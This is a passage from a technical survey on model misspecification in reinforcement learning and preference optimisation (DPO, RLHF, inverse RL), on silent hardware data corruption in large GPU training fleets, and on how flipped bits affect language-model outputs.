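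In the second half, the learner chooses between (2, 1), which is worth 0.5, and (0, 0), which is worth 0. It predicts −0.5 for (2, 1). If the first half was long enough, the bonus is too small to make up the difference, and the learner picks (0, 0) for the rest of the run. It loses 0.5 per round even though the linear model is never wrong by more than 0.01.

Their correction adds another bonus equal to ε times the total influence of past rounds on the prediction. For (2, 1) this is about 3, so the learner tries the action and discovers its value. The correction requires the learner to know ε. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) extends the approach to broader classes of models, and its algorithms also take the misspecification level as an input. In practice someone has to guess this level. Guessing too low weakens the protection,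 and guessing too high makes the learner spend time on poor actions.

### Long sequences of decisions

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of decisions in which each action earns a reward and moves the system to a new state. The probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that a small misspecification can make reinforcement learning problems impractical to solve. A troubleshooting script with 30 two-way decisions has about a billion possible endings. If only one ending solves the caller's problem and earns a reward of 1, and the others earn nothing, a program without further information would have to try about half a billion paths on average to find it.

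Du and colleagues again use almost perpendicular directions, this time to construct features that predict the value of every action to within ε. The number of features needed grows only in proportion to the number of decisions divided by ε². Even with these features, the number of trials needed to find the reward is exponential in the number of decisions, including when the program knows the whole script except the reward's location. The result for policies is harsher, because finding the best policy can take exponentially many trials even when a simple linear rule describes it exactly.

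Lattimore and colleagues have a positive result for MDPs too, under stronger conditions. The learner must have a simulator that can start from any state, and the features must approximate the value of every policy to within ε. Its loss is then of order

ε√d/(1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With ε = 0.01, d = 400 and γ = 0.9, this is 20. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the guarantee is empty. An ε of 0.0001 would bring it down to 0.2.

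Du and colleagues also list assumptions that avoid the exponential cost:

- The features predict the best achievable values exactly, and every action has a certain outcome.
- The features predict the value of every policy exactly, and the learner has a simulator.
- The model of the transitions is accurate in total over all the possible next states, rather than only for each next state separately.
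- The learner's starting states cover the places that a good policy visits. Approximate features are then enough.
- The learner can watch an expert whose policy is linear in the features.

The last of these may be the most practical for the help desk. Recordings of an experienced agent solving the problem would show the program the right path, so it would not have to search a billion endings.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that misspecification has a larger effect when recorded data cover only some of the states, and that it also changes which states the data need to cover. According to the paper, nobody yet has a precise account of how these errors interact, along with algorithms that handle both.

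### Planning for the worst model in a set

A planner who doubts the transition probabilities can choose a policy that does well under every plausible version of them. A robust MDP replaces the single transition model with a set 𝒫, and the planner solves

max over policies π of min over models p in 𝒫 of the expected total reward.

For a general set this is very hard. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Most work therefore assumes that the set is rectangular. In the simplest version, an imaginary opponent picks the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. The planner can then work backwards from later states to earlier ones with

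v(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s,a,s′) + γv(s′)],

where v(s) is the best guaranteed value from state s. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits this method to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

The size of the set matters a great deal. Suppose the help desk manager has 100 extra calls each morning and can give them either to the desk's own staff, who would resolve 65, or to a contractor, who would resolve all 100 if its system is up and none if it is down. The manager estimates a 0.8 chance that the system is up. The table gives the expected number of resolved calls.

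| Assumed range for the chance | Own staff | Contractor, worst case | Robust choice | Result if the chance is 0.8 | Result if the chance is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.8 | 65 | 80 | contractor | 80 | 60 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 65 | 70 | contractor | 80 | 60 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 65 | 60 | own staff | 65 | 65 |

Using the widest range loses 15 calls a day if the original estimate is right and gains five if the chance is really 0.6. If those are the only two possibilities, caution is better on average only when the manager gives 0.6 a probability above 75%. The robust criterion doesn't use such probabilities, and it guarantees nothing if the truth lies outside the set.

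Rectangular sets can be too large even when each range is right. Suppose there are another 100 calls in the afternoon, which would go to the contractor's other site. The two sites share technicians, so one is more reliable when the other is less so, and their chances of being up always add up to 1.6. Sending all the calls to the contractor resolves 160 a day on average, however the 1.6 is divided between the sites. But a rectangular set includes the impossible case where both chances are 0.6, which gives a worst case of 120. The robust planner therefore keeps the calls in house and resolves 130 a day, 30 fewer than the contractor would.

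*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes rectangular sets as potentially very conservative because, in many applications, the transition probabilities depend on common causes. It proposes a model in which all these probabilities depend on a few shared factors. A planner who included the shared technicians in the model would choose the contractor.

### A wrong model of what people prefer

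In all of these problems, the learner at least sees the reward. Developers who want a chatbot to give good answers have to infer the reward from people's choices, which requires a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response y a score r(y) and assumes that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A one-point advantage means that 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring response, and a two-point advantage means 88%.

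The model assumes that one score per reply explains every comparison. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways this assumption fails, including cycles and raters with different tastes. Suppose a third of the raters rank three replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. If the raters compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three replies the same score. If nobody compares A with C, the fit scores A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It then predicts that 80% of raters prefer A to C, when only 33% do.

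Anonymous comparisons can also hide a disagreement completely. If half of the raters always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones, the split is 50–50, just as it would be if no rater had a preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify such groups, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a fitted reward can therefore act as a hidden rule for weighing different people's preferences.

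Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what people do, so it too relies on a model of human choice. Some mistakes in that model are harmless. If people follow the Bradley-Terry formula but choose more randomly than the analyst assumes, the inferred differences in reward all shrink by the same factor, so the best action stays the same.

A wrong assumption about patience does more harm. Suppose a caller values a full repair at 10 and a quick fix at 3, and discounts the future by half each day. Offered a quick fix now or a full repair in two days, the caller compares 3 with 2.5 and takes the quick fix. An analyst who assumes the caller is perfectly patient concludes from this choice that the full repair is worth less than 3 to the caller. If a program based on this conclusion can later provide either one immediately, it will choose the quick fix, and the caller will lose 7.

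In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate study how far people can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They conclude that even mild misspecification can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

### Is direct preference optimisation misspecified?

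In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to raters' comparisons and then train the chatbot to maximise

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Here π is the chatbot's distribution over responses, π_ref is its distribution before this training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from π_ref. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a cheaper method that skips the separate reward model. If π could be any distribution at all, the best one would satisfy

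r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + a constant.

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits π to the comparisons directly.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that a real network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so it can't produce every distribution and can express only some rewards in this form. If the true reward isn't one of them, DPO picks the closest one the network can express, as measured by KL divergence weighted by how often raters compared each pair.

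Their counterexample has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0, all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. The model can't make B more likely without making A less likely.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. Raters prefer A 73% of the time, and with β = 1 DPO matches this by setting θ = 1. The probability of B, the best response, falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls to 1.85. RLHF with the correct reward would set θ to about −1, which raises the probability of B to 67% and the average reward to 2.42. Neither poor coverage nor a lack of data explains the failure, because the model started with equal probabilities for all responses, the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and more comparisons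 would not help.

The counterexample depends on an uneven choice of pairs. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO sets θ to about −0.43 and improves the model. DPO moves θ in the wrong direction only if comparisons of A and C make up more than about 65% of the total, with the rest split evenly between the other two pairs. Gopalan and colleagues prove that such failures can happen, but they don't prove that they are common.

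Their repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response in the training data. It restricts these numbers to changes that wouldn't affect the RLHF solution when β is large. In the example, the numbers can raise the rewards of A and B by the same amount, because a small change in θ raises the probability of one by as much as it lowers the other's. Measured from C, the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The extra numbers can account for 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which leaves −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the model can express those with θ = −0.5. The average reward rises to 2.20, but this gain is only about half of RLHF's because β = 1 is not large. Under the theorem, the two solutions agree as β grows.

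Gopalan and colleagues also measured the effect on three language models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Before preference training, the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. After training on separate, general preference data, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO beat DPO in every test they report, although another variant, IPO, did slightly better in one test of a smaller model. These results favor AuxDPO, but they don't establish that misspecification held DPO back, because the two extra numbers AuxDPO uses for each training pair could help in other ways.

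### Replies and newer results

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, trace the problem to the starting model instead. Suppose raters prefer one response by a reward difference of 1, but the starting model makes the other response 20 times as likely. With β = 0.5, the best RLHF policy multiplies the odds of the preferred response by e², or about 7.4, so the other response is still 2.7 times as likely. They claim that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the best RLHF policy always favours the preferred response, and they propose a constraint that makes the final model do so.

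The example supports a narrower conclusion. With unlimited Bradley-Terry data and no limit on the policy, DPO minimizes its loss when its policy too multiplies the odds by e², so both methods arrive at the same policy. That policy ranks the two responses wrongly because the penalty holds it close to a bad starting model. The constraint may well be useful, but here it corrects a shortcoming of both methods. Gopalan and colleagues make a different argument, about networks that can't represent the ideal policy.

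RLHF isn't always the safer choice, because its reward model can be misspecified too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that whether RLHF or DPO performs better depends on which part is misspecified. Its experiments support the theory but used only small models. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues) proposes a method that remains consistent if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct.

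The problem of the 100 scripts also arises when a system optimises an inferred reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) illustrates it with three actions. The best one accounts for 93% of the data, so the estimates for the other two are poor, and one of them may look best by chance. The remedy is to fit several reward estimates and choose the action whose lowest estimate is highest. This protects against errors that differ between estimates, but not against an error they all share, such as a wrong model of the raters.

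## Which hardware faults occur in machine-learning systems, and how often?

For decades, the standard example of a silent hardware error was a bit flip caused by a particle strike. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per million devices, compared with about one per thousand for silent data corruption, which often comes from defective silicon. Meta gives no time period for either figure, so they are more useful for comparing the two causes than for predicting how often a machine will have a fault.

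Two reports in 2021 drew attention to defective processors. Hochschild and colleagues at Google traced silent errors to manufacturing defects in processor cores and, as *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) recounts, found more of them than software engineers expect. Dixit and colleagues at Meta reported corruption across a fleet of machines in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021). In one case, a single wrong calculation made rows disappear from a data-processing job. Error-correcting code in memory doesn't catch these errors, because the answer is already wrong when the processor sends it to memory.

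### Rates in large training runs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times, including 47 planned stops. Of the 419 unexpected ones, Meta attributed 148 to faulty GPUs, 72 to GPU memory, 54 to software bugs and six to silent data corruption. Silent corruption therefore stopped the job about once every nine days, while something unexpected stopped it every 3.1 hours. (Zheng and colleagues quote a hardware failure every 2.78 hours for this run, but that figure also counts the planned stops and the software bugs.)

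Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, count 678 unexpected interruptions in a later Meta training job that used about 32,000 GPUs. They attribute 37 of these to silent corruption or other numerical trouble, such as NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation like 0/0). Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, an average of about five interruptions per server. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, jumped by more than 10 million.

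ByteDance's figures come from a detector that ran during its training jobs. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, report 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs uses 240,000 GPU-hours a day, so at this rate the time between detected incidents would be

35,000,000 / (18 × 240,000) ≈ 8.1 days.

The table converts all the rates to 10,000 chips.

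| Operator | Chips and time | Silent corruption counted | Rate for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,000 GPUs, 54 days | 6 interruptions | one every 14 days |
| Meta, later job | 32,000 GPUs, about 74 days (estimate) | 37 interruptions, including other numerical trouble | one every 6 days |
| ByteDance | 35 million GPU-hours | 18 incidents | one every 8 days |
| Google, Gemini | a "large fleet" of Google's own chips | one expected every week or two | unknown |

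The 74-day estimate assumes eight GPUs per server and uses the job's average of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Google's figure, from *Gemini* (2023), is what the company expected for its fleet, not a count.

The similar rates in the last column are partly a coincidence, because the companies counted different things. Meta counted corruption that stopped a job. ByteDance counted 18 incidents, but only three led to a visible training failure, which would be one every 49 days on 10,000 GPUs. The other 15 might have gone unnoticed without the detector. Meta's jobs may also have had corruption that nobody noticed.

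ByteDance's rate is a lower bound for its own jobs. The detector checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications and attention operations (the steps in which a language model combines information from different tokens) to keep the slowdown to 0.86%. The detector skipped some operations outside the main layers, and engineers used other means to find one more GPU with a fault in those operations. Another GPU triggered six warnings in a month, but Lei and colleagues couldn't reproduce the fault with offline tools. ByteDance had removed visibly unhealthy GPUs before training began, so a fleet without that screening would probably have more incidents.

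The rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 18 incidents. If they followed a Poisson distribution, a 95% interval would run from about one incident every five days to one every 14 days on 10,000 GPUs. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because several incidents came from the same GPUs, which makes the counts more variable than they would be under a Poisson distribution.

There were 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, so the rate may have fallen. Lei and colleagues attribute the decline to the removal of faulty GPUs. That is plausible, but a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten even if the rate were constant.

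### When defects appear

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance. Thirteen had interrupted training jobs, and the other 10 had failed stress tests that used real training workloads.

Zheng and colleagues also looked at when each confirmed case in ByteDance's production environment first came to light. They found 25% during burn-in, the testing before a GPU enters service. Another 25% appeared within the first two months, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. They conclude that the GPUs wore out gradually rather than leaving the factory defective. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy computation slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

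The dates alone are weak evidence of wear, because they show when someone found the defect, not when it began. A GPU that makes a mistake once in many millions of calculations could be defective from its first day and go undetected for a year. Better evidence is that the error rate usually rose after a GPU started producing silent errors.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied machines that a cloud provider had removed from service. They attribute most silent corruption in large training runs to latent defects, which cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough stress. A small flaw from the factory may need a year of heavy use before it causes errors, so testing a machine only on the day of delivery isn't enough.

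Restarting a GPU doesn't repair it either. Lei and colleagues restarted one that a diagnostic tool had flagged for a memory fault, and it passed every offline test. A month later the corruption returned, and the tool reported the same fault. They reproduced all 18 of their incidents on the affected GPUs, though the time between errors ranged from seconds to days.

### Which calculations go wrong

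A GPU runs small programs called kernels, each of which does one kind of operation. On four of Zheng and colleagues' 23 GPUs, the first kernel to go wrong was an ordinary matrix multiplication. On another four it was part of a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and on three it was attention. Six other kernels were each the first to go wrong on two GPUs. A test that only multiplies matrices therefore exercises just one of these nine kernels.

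Whether a faulty GPU gives wrong results can also depend on the number format. Zheng and colleagues tested the four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication in six formats. Three of the GPUs gave wrong results with 32-bit numbers and three with 64-bit numbers, while all four multiplied correctly in both 16-bit formats. Zheng and colleagues suggest that high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger and contain more transistors.

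Four GPUs are too few to show that 16-bit arithmetic is safe. In one of the faulty GPUs that Lei and colleagues studied, the matrix circuits of a single execution unit made mistakes when multiplying 16-bit numbers. The ordinary arithmetic circuits in the same unit gave correct results for the same inputs.

Some defects also depend on the values of the inputs. One GPU mentioned earlier computed 32-bit products incorrectly only within certain ranges, but two others did so in every range that Zheng and colleagues tried. Lei and colleagues multiplied the two input matrices of a faulty calculation by different constants, and the errors appeared only at some scales. A model's numbers change during training, so a GPU may work correctly for weeks before it receives inputs that expose the defect.

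Even inputs that can trigger an error may not do so every time. In Zheng and colleagues' replays, error rates ranged from 100% down to 10⁻⁶%, or one in 100 million. If an error occurs in a fraction p of replays, a tester needs about 3/p replays for a 95% chance of seeing it. That is about 300 replays for an error that appears 1% of the time and 300 million for the rarest one, which would take more than nine years at one replay per second.

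The same calculation can also produce different wrong answers. Lei and colleagues repeated one faulty matrix multiplication 920,000 times. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

### Do memory errors or heat give a warning?

Zheng and colleagues found no useful warning in the error-correction counts or temperatures of their defective GPUs. They also ruled out memory as a source of silent corruption in their cases, because error-correcting code protects it. But at the same company, Lei and colleagues found a GPU that saved a value during one stage of a training step and later read it back with one bit changed. The error-correcting code did not report a problem.

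Operators can't identify bad GPUs by looking for hot ones, but heat may still make a defect more active. Meta lists temperature, voltage and clock frequency among the conditions that affect silent errors. This doesn't contradict the ByteDance result, because a GPU at a normal temperature could have a defect that would appear less often if the chip were cooler.

Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, studied double-bit memory errors on Summit, a supercomputer with 27,648 GPUs. They linked these errors to high power use but found no significant correlation with higher temperatures. The errors always end the job, so they aren't silent, and the findings may not apply to faulty arithmetic.

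### How many defective GPUs do offline tests find?

Offline tests run while a GPU isn't doing production work. ByteDance's papers give very different figures for the tests' recall, the share of defective GPUs that the tests find.

Zheng and colleagues tried three offline detection methods on GPUs with confirmed defects. The standard hardware tools found 30% of the defective GPUs, and GPU-Burn, a stress test, found 20%. PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors, found the most, at 37.5%. Together the three methods could find at most 87.5%, and only if no two of them caught the same GPU.

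Lei and colleagues, by contrast, cite earlier work on a system called ByteRobust, which reported a recall of about 70% for a manufacturer's diagnostic suite in production. When they ran the manufacturer's diagnostics on eight GPUs with known silent faults, the tests detected faults in only two. This is unlikely to be chance, because a test with 70% recall would find two or fewer of the eight only about 1% of the time.

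The main reason is probably that all eight GPUs had passed strict offline testing before they entered the training cluster. Suppose 100 defective GPUs arrive from the factory and a test catches 70. The 30 that enter service are the ones the test missed, so running it again will find only those whose defects have got worse or happen to show up this time. The test's recall on these 30 could be close to zero even though it caught 70% of the original 100.

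The same selection probably lowers Zheng and colleagues' figures, since many of their GPUs had passed earlier checks and then failed in training. The higher figure therefore better suits an operator testing a new delivery, if the new GPUs have similar defects. An operator who suspects a GPU that has already passed the tests can expect a figure closer to 20–40%, and would do better to replay the workload that raised the suspicion.

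All of these percentages leave out GPUs whose defects no method has found, so the true recall is probably lower. Meta (2022) had a similar experience with CPUs. Short tests run alongside production work took 15 days to find 70% of the corruption that tests during maintenance could take six months to find. Only the maintenance tests found the remaining 30%.

### Evidence from other operators

Most of the detailed evidence on defective GPUs comes from two ByteDance studies. They share several contributors and may include some of the same GPUs, so their agreement on persistent defects isn't fully independent confirmation. ByteDance's hardware, cooling, workloads and tests could also affect the results.

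Meta's seven bad servers are the best support from elsewhere. If the 37 interruptions had been random events spread over about 4,000 servers, almost all of them would have hit different servers. Ma and colleagues studied another company's machines and also found that some wrong values differed from the correct ones by large factors, though mismatches were generally rare. But those machines had already failed automated checks, so we can't infer from them how common such defects are in a fleet.

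Other operators have published more about faults that hardware reports. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) analysed errors on 1,056 GPUs at the University of Illinois over 11.7 million GPU-hours. At ByteDance's rate, those GPUs would have had about six silent incidents in that time, but a log of reported errors wouldn't contain them.

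*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes hardware problems almost every week in a training run on 480 GPUs. In Meta's Llama 3 run, about 78% of unexpected interruptions had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 480 GPUs would have one such interruption every five or six days. Rates of visible failure therefore look fairly consistent between these two operators, but there is too little public data to make the same comparison for silent failures.

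### Real defects and injected bit flips

Many experiments on hardware faults use a simpler kind of error, in which the experimenter flips one bit of a randomly chosen number and observes the effect. This imitates a particle strike reasonably well, but it differs from defects in the field in several ways.

A defective GPU can make errors repeatedly, and they may be close together in its output. Lei and colleagues compared the 768 by 2,048 matrix from one faulty multiplication with the correct result. The errors formed a regular pattern, mostly in runs of four neighbouring values, which helped them trace the fault to a single execution unit.

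In Tung and colleagues' simulation of permanent GPU faults, wrong values also recurred at regular intervals, such as every 4, 8 or 16 memory positions, probably because a GPU processes numbers in groups that share circuits. Faults in the circuits that schedule work often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one GPU processing block, while faults in the arithmetic circuits usually affected fewer values.

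In the simulation, the exponent bits, which set a number's scale, were also the least likely to change. Only about 1% of the corrupted values were NaN or infinity, which are the easiest for software to notice. A flip at a random position has a one in four chance of hitting the exponent in a 32-bit floating-point number, and a one in two chance in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. If real GPUs behave like the simulated one, an experiment that flips every bit with equal probability will therefore produce too many extreme errors.

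Bit-flip experiments may underestimate the damage from repeated errors, because a typical experiment may include only one. A GPU that produces one error in every 100 training steps will produce about 100 in 10,000 steps. Overall, the experiments could either overestimate or underestimate the damage.

Tung and colleagues' simulation is limited because it used short test programs with artificial inputs and modelled every defect as a stuck-at fault. Such a fault should give the same wrong answer whenever the same inputs reach it in the same way. This fits the GPUs that failed in every replay, but all the incidents Lei and colleagues studied were irregular, even when they reran the same program. A signal that sometimes arrives slightly too late would explain the irregularity better, and Tung and colleagues cite research that identifies such timing problems as a major source of silent corruption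 in ordinary processors.

They argue that a late signal would spread through the same circuits as a stuck one and so produce a similar pattern of wrong values. The similarity in pattern is plausible, but the simulation can't show how often the errors would occur. Tung and colleagues recommend that experimenters draw injected errors from the measured mix of zeros, multi-bit changes and repeated positions. An experiment imitating the GPUs in ByteDance's cluster would also have to keep the fault on one device and trigger it only for some inputs, and only some of the time.

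## What does a hardware fault do to a trained model's output?

When a faulty chip changes a number in a trained model, the answer can stay the same or turn into gibberish, depending partly on which bit flips.

### One flipped bit in a weight of 0.5

Computers usually store a model's numbers in a floating-point format, which has one bit for the sign (s), several for an exponent (e) and the rest for a fraction (f) between 0 and 1. An ordinary number then has the value

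(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻ᵇ × (1 + f),

where b is a constant that belongs to the format. Bfloat16 has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits, and its b is 127. Float16, another 16-bit format, has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and its b is 15.

Suppose one of a model's weights (the parameters that multiply its inputs) is 0.5, or 2⁻¹. In bfloat16, the stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If a hardware fault flips the first of these bits to 1, the stored exponent rises by 128 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In float16, the stored exponent is 14, or 01110. Flipping its first bit raises it by only 16, so the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

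| Bit that flips | Result in bfloat16 | Result in float16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 32,768 |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 0.002 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.504 | about 0.5005 |

Only a flip in the top exponent bit makes a weight enormous. It almost always does so, because this bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, a range that includes nearly all the weights of a typical language model. Other flips mostly shrink the weight or change it modestly, and a network with billions of weights can usually tolerate losing one.

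Integer formats have no exponent, so they limit the damage. To save memory, many developers store weights as 8-bit or 4-bit integers that share a scale. With a scale of 0.01, the weight 0.5 becomes the integer 50. Signed 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127, and the worst single flip turns 50 into −78, so the weight becomes −0.78. No flip in the integer can push the weight beyond 1.28 in either direction. (The scale is usually a floating-point number, so a flip there could still do great damage to every weight that shares it, but scales occupy little of the memory.)

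Experiments match this arithmetic. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, flipped two bits of a random weight in Qwen2.5-7B. The 8-bit and 4-bit integer versions kept nearly 100% of their performance, while the bfloat16 version lost noticeably more. Among the floating-point formats, float16 held up best and bfloat16 worst. The 32-bit format came in between because it has as many exponent bits as bfloat16 but twice as many bits in total, so a random flip is half as likely to hit the top exponent bit.

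### From a prompt to an answer

A language model uses the same weights for every user. Its activations are the values it computes for a particular input, and each token has a row of a few thousand of them. The rows pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention first combines information from different tokens, then a pair of layers processes each token separately, widening its row and narrowing it again.

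Each of these two stages adds its result to the row it started from, which is called a residual connection. Normalisation rescales the row to a standard size before each stage. After the last block, an output layer turns the latest token's row into a score for every possible next token.

Suppose a customer sends the help desk's chatbot a question of 200 tokens. The model processes all 200 together and saves some of the results in a key-value (KV) cache. It then generates the answer one token at a time, adding each token to the input for the next. A wrong token early in the answer therefore becomes part of the input for every token after it.

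### How one wrong number spreads

Most of the work consists of matrix multiplications, Y = XW, where X has one row per token and W contains the weights. The result for token t and feature j is

Yₜⱼ = Σᵢ XₜᵢWᵢⱼ.

If the weight Wᵢⱼ is wrong, feature j is wrong for all 200 tokens. The next multiplication then spreads the error to every feature. The weight stays wrong for each new token of the answer until somebody reloads the model.

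A calculation error may instead affect a single value, Yₜⱼ. The next layer spreads the error across token t's row, but the other 199 rows remain correct until attention combines the rows. Sun and colleagues traced examples of both patterns. In their calculation-error example, the next normalisation removed most of the damage before it reached other tokens.

How well normalisation contains an error depends on the error's size. Suppose a row has 4,096 activations of size 1, and one of them becomes 10. Normalisation divides the row by its root mean square, which rises by only about 1%, so the other 4,095 values barely change. If the bad value is 32,768 instead, the root mean square rises to 512, so the bad value becomes 64 and all the others become about 0.002. Normalisation limits the bad value to 64, but the useful information about that token has almost vanished.

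Residual connections also help more with moderate errors than with very large ones. If one layer's result is slightly wrong, the input that bypassed the layer is still correct, and the sum of the two may be close enough. But if the result contains an enormous value, the residual connections carry it into every later block.

### How much accuracy does one fault cost?

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) measured how a single flipped bit affects three open models from Microsoft, DeepSeek and Google, with between 3.8 and 8.5 billion parameters. The 13 tasks included multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. In each run, their tool, LLMFI, flipped one bit of a random float16 activation or weight while the model processed the prompt, generated the first token or generated a later one. They repeated each test ten times per question and had the model always choose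 the highest-scoring token, so that random sampling couldn't change the answer.

The table gives the average loss for the three models, in percentage points, on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short programs (HumanEval).

| Task | Accuracy without a fault | Faulty value | Fault while processing the prompt | Fault at the first token | Fault at a later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
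| BoolQ | 83.7% | activation | 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | weight | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | 61.2% | activation | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 61.2% | weight | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| HumanEval | 42.4% | activation | 2.3 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| HumanEval | 42.4% | weight | 4.2 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

The worst single result was for Google's Gemma on HumanEval, where faulty weights at the first token reduced accuracy from 32.2% to 26.9%. Small losses don't always indicate resilience, because a model already scoring near chance has little accuracy to lose. On XCOPA, a two-choice test in less common languages, the models averaged only 56% without any fault.

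On BoolQ, the first token is the answer, so faults after it don't change the answer. The effect of an earlier fault depends on which token it hits. LLMFI treats generating the first token as a separate step in which the model processes only the last token of the prompt. A calculation error in that step must affect the row that determines the answer. A random calculation error while the model processes the customer's 200-token question would hit that row about once in 200 times.

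The average losses are small because only a few flips do serious damage. When Huang and colleagues always flipped the top exponent bit of an activation while Microsoft's Phi processed BoolQ prompts, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 62.8%. Flipping any other bit left accuracy above 80%. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, so this bit alone should lower average accuracy by about 21.2/16 = 1.3 points, which matches the measured loss for random flips.

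Error-correcting code can repair single bit flips in memory, so *ReaLM* (2025) injects only calculation errors, and Sun and colleagues flip two bits when they corrupt a weight. Two flips are twice as likely as one to include the top exponent bit. Over all 13 tasks, Phi averaged 65.5% without a fault, 64.0% with one flipped bit in a weight and 61.9% with two. The second flip more than doubled the drop in average score, from 1.5 to 3.6 points.

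### Which parts of a model are most sensitive?

Huang and colleagues found that calculation errors did the most harm in the last three or four blocks, probably because fewer layers remained to dampen them, but the difference was small. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Phi scored 85.2% without faults, between 81.3% and 82.2% with faults in the first 29 blocks, and about 80.3% with faults in the last three. Faults in the earlier blocks therefore lowered the score by 3 to 4 points, compared with about 5 points for faults in the last three.

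Faults did more damage in layers that narrow a row than in layers that widen it. With faults in the narrowing layer of the last block, BoolQ accuracy fell to 76.8%, 72.1% and 74.6% in the three models, a loss of 7 to 10 points. Huang and colleagues explain that a widening layer spreads a disturbance over more values (16,384 instead of 3,072 in Phi), while a narrowing layer concentrates it. The position of the layers may also contribute, because the narrowing layer's result goes straight into the residual sum, while the widening layer's result first passes through the narrowing layer. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

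The KV cache was less sensitive to faults than the weights, with average losses on ARC of 0.2 to 0.8 points. But the effect varied greatly between layers. Faults in the cache of Phi's layer 8 left accuracy at 82.5%, while faults in layer 9 reduced it to 73.3%.

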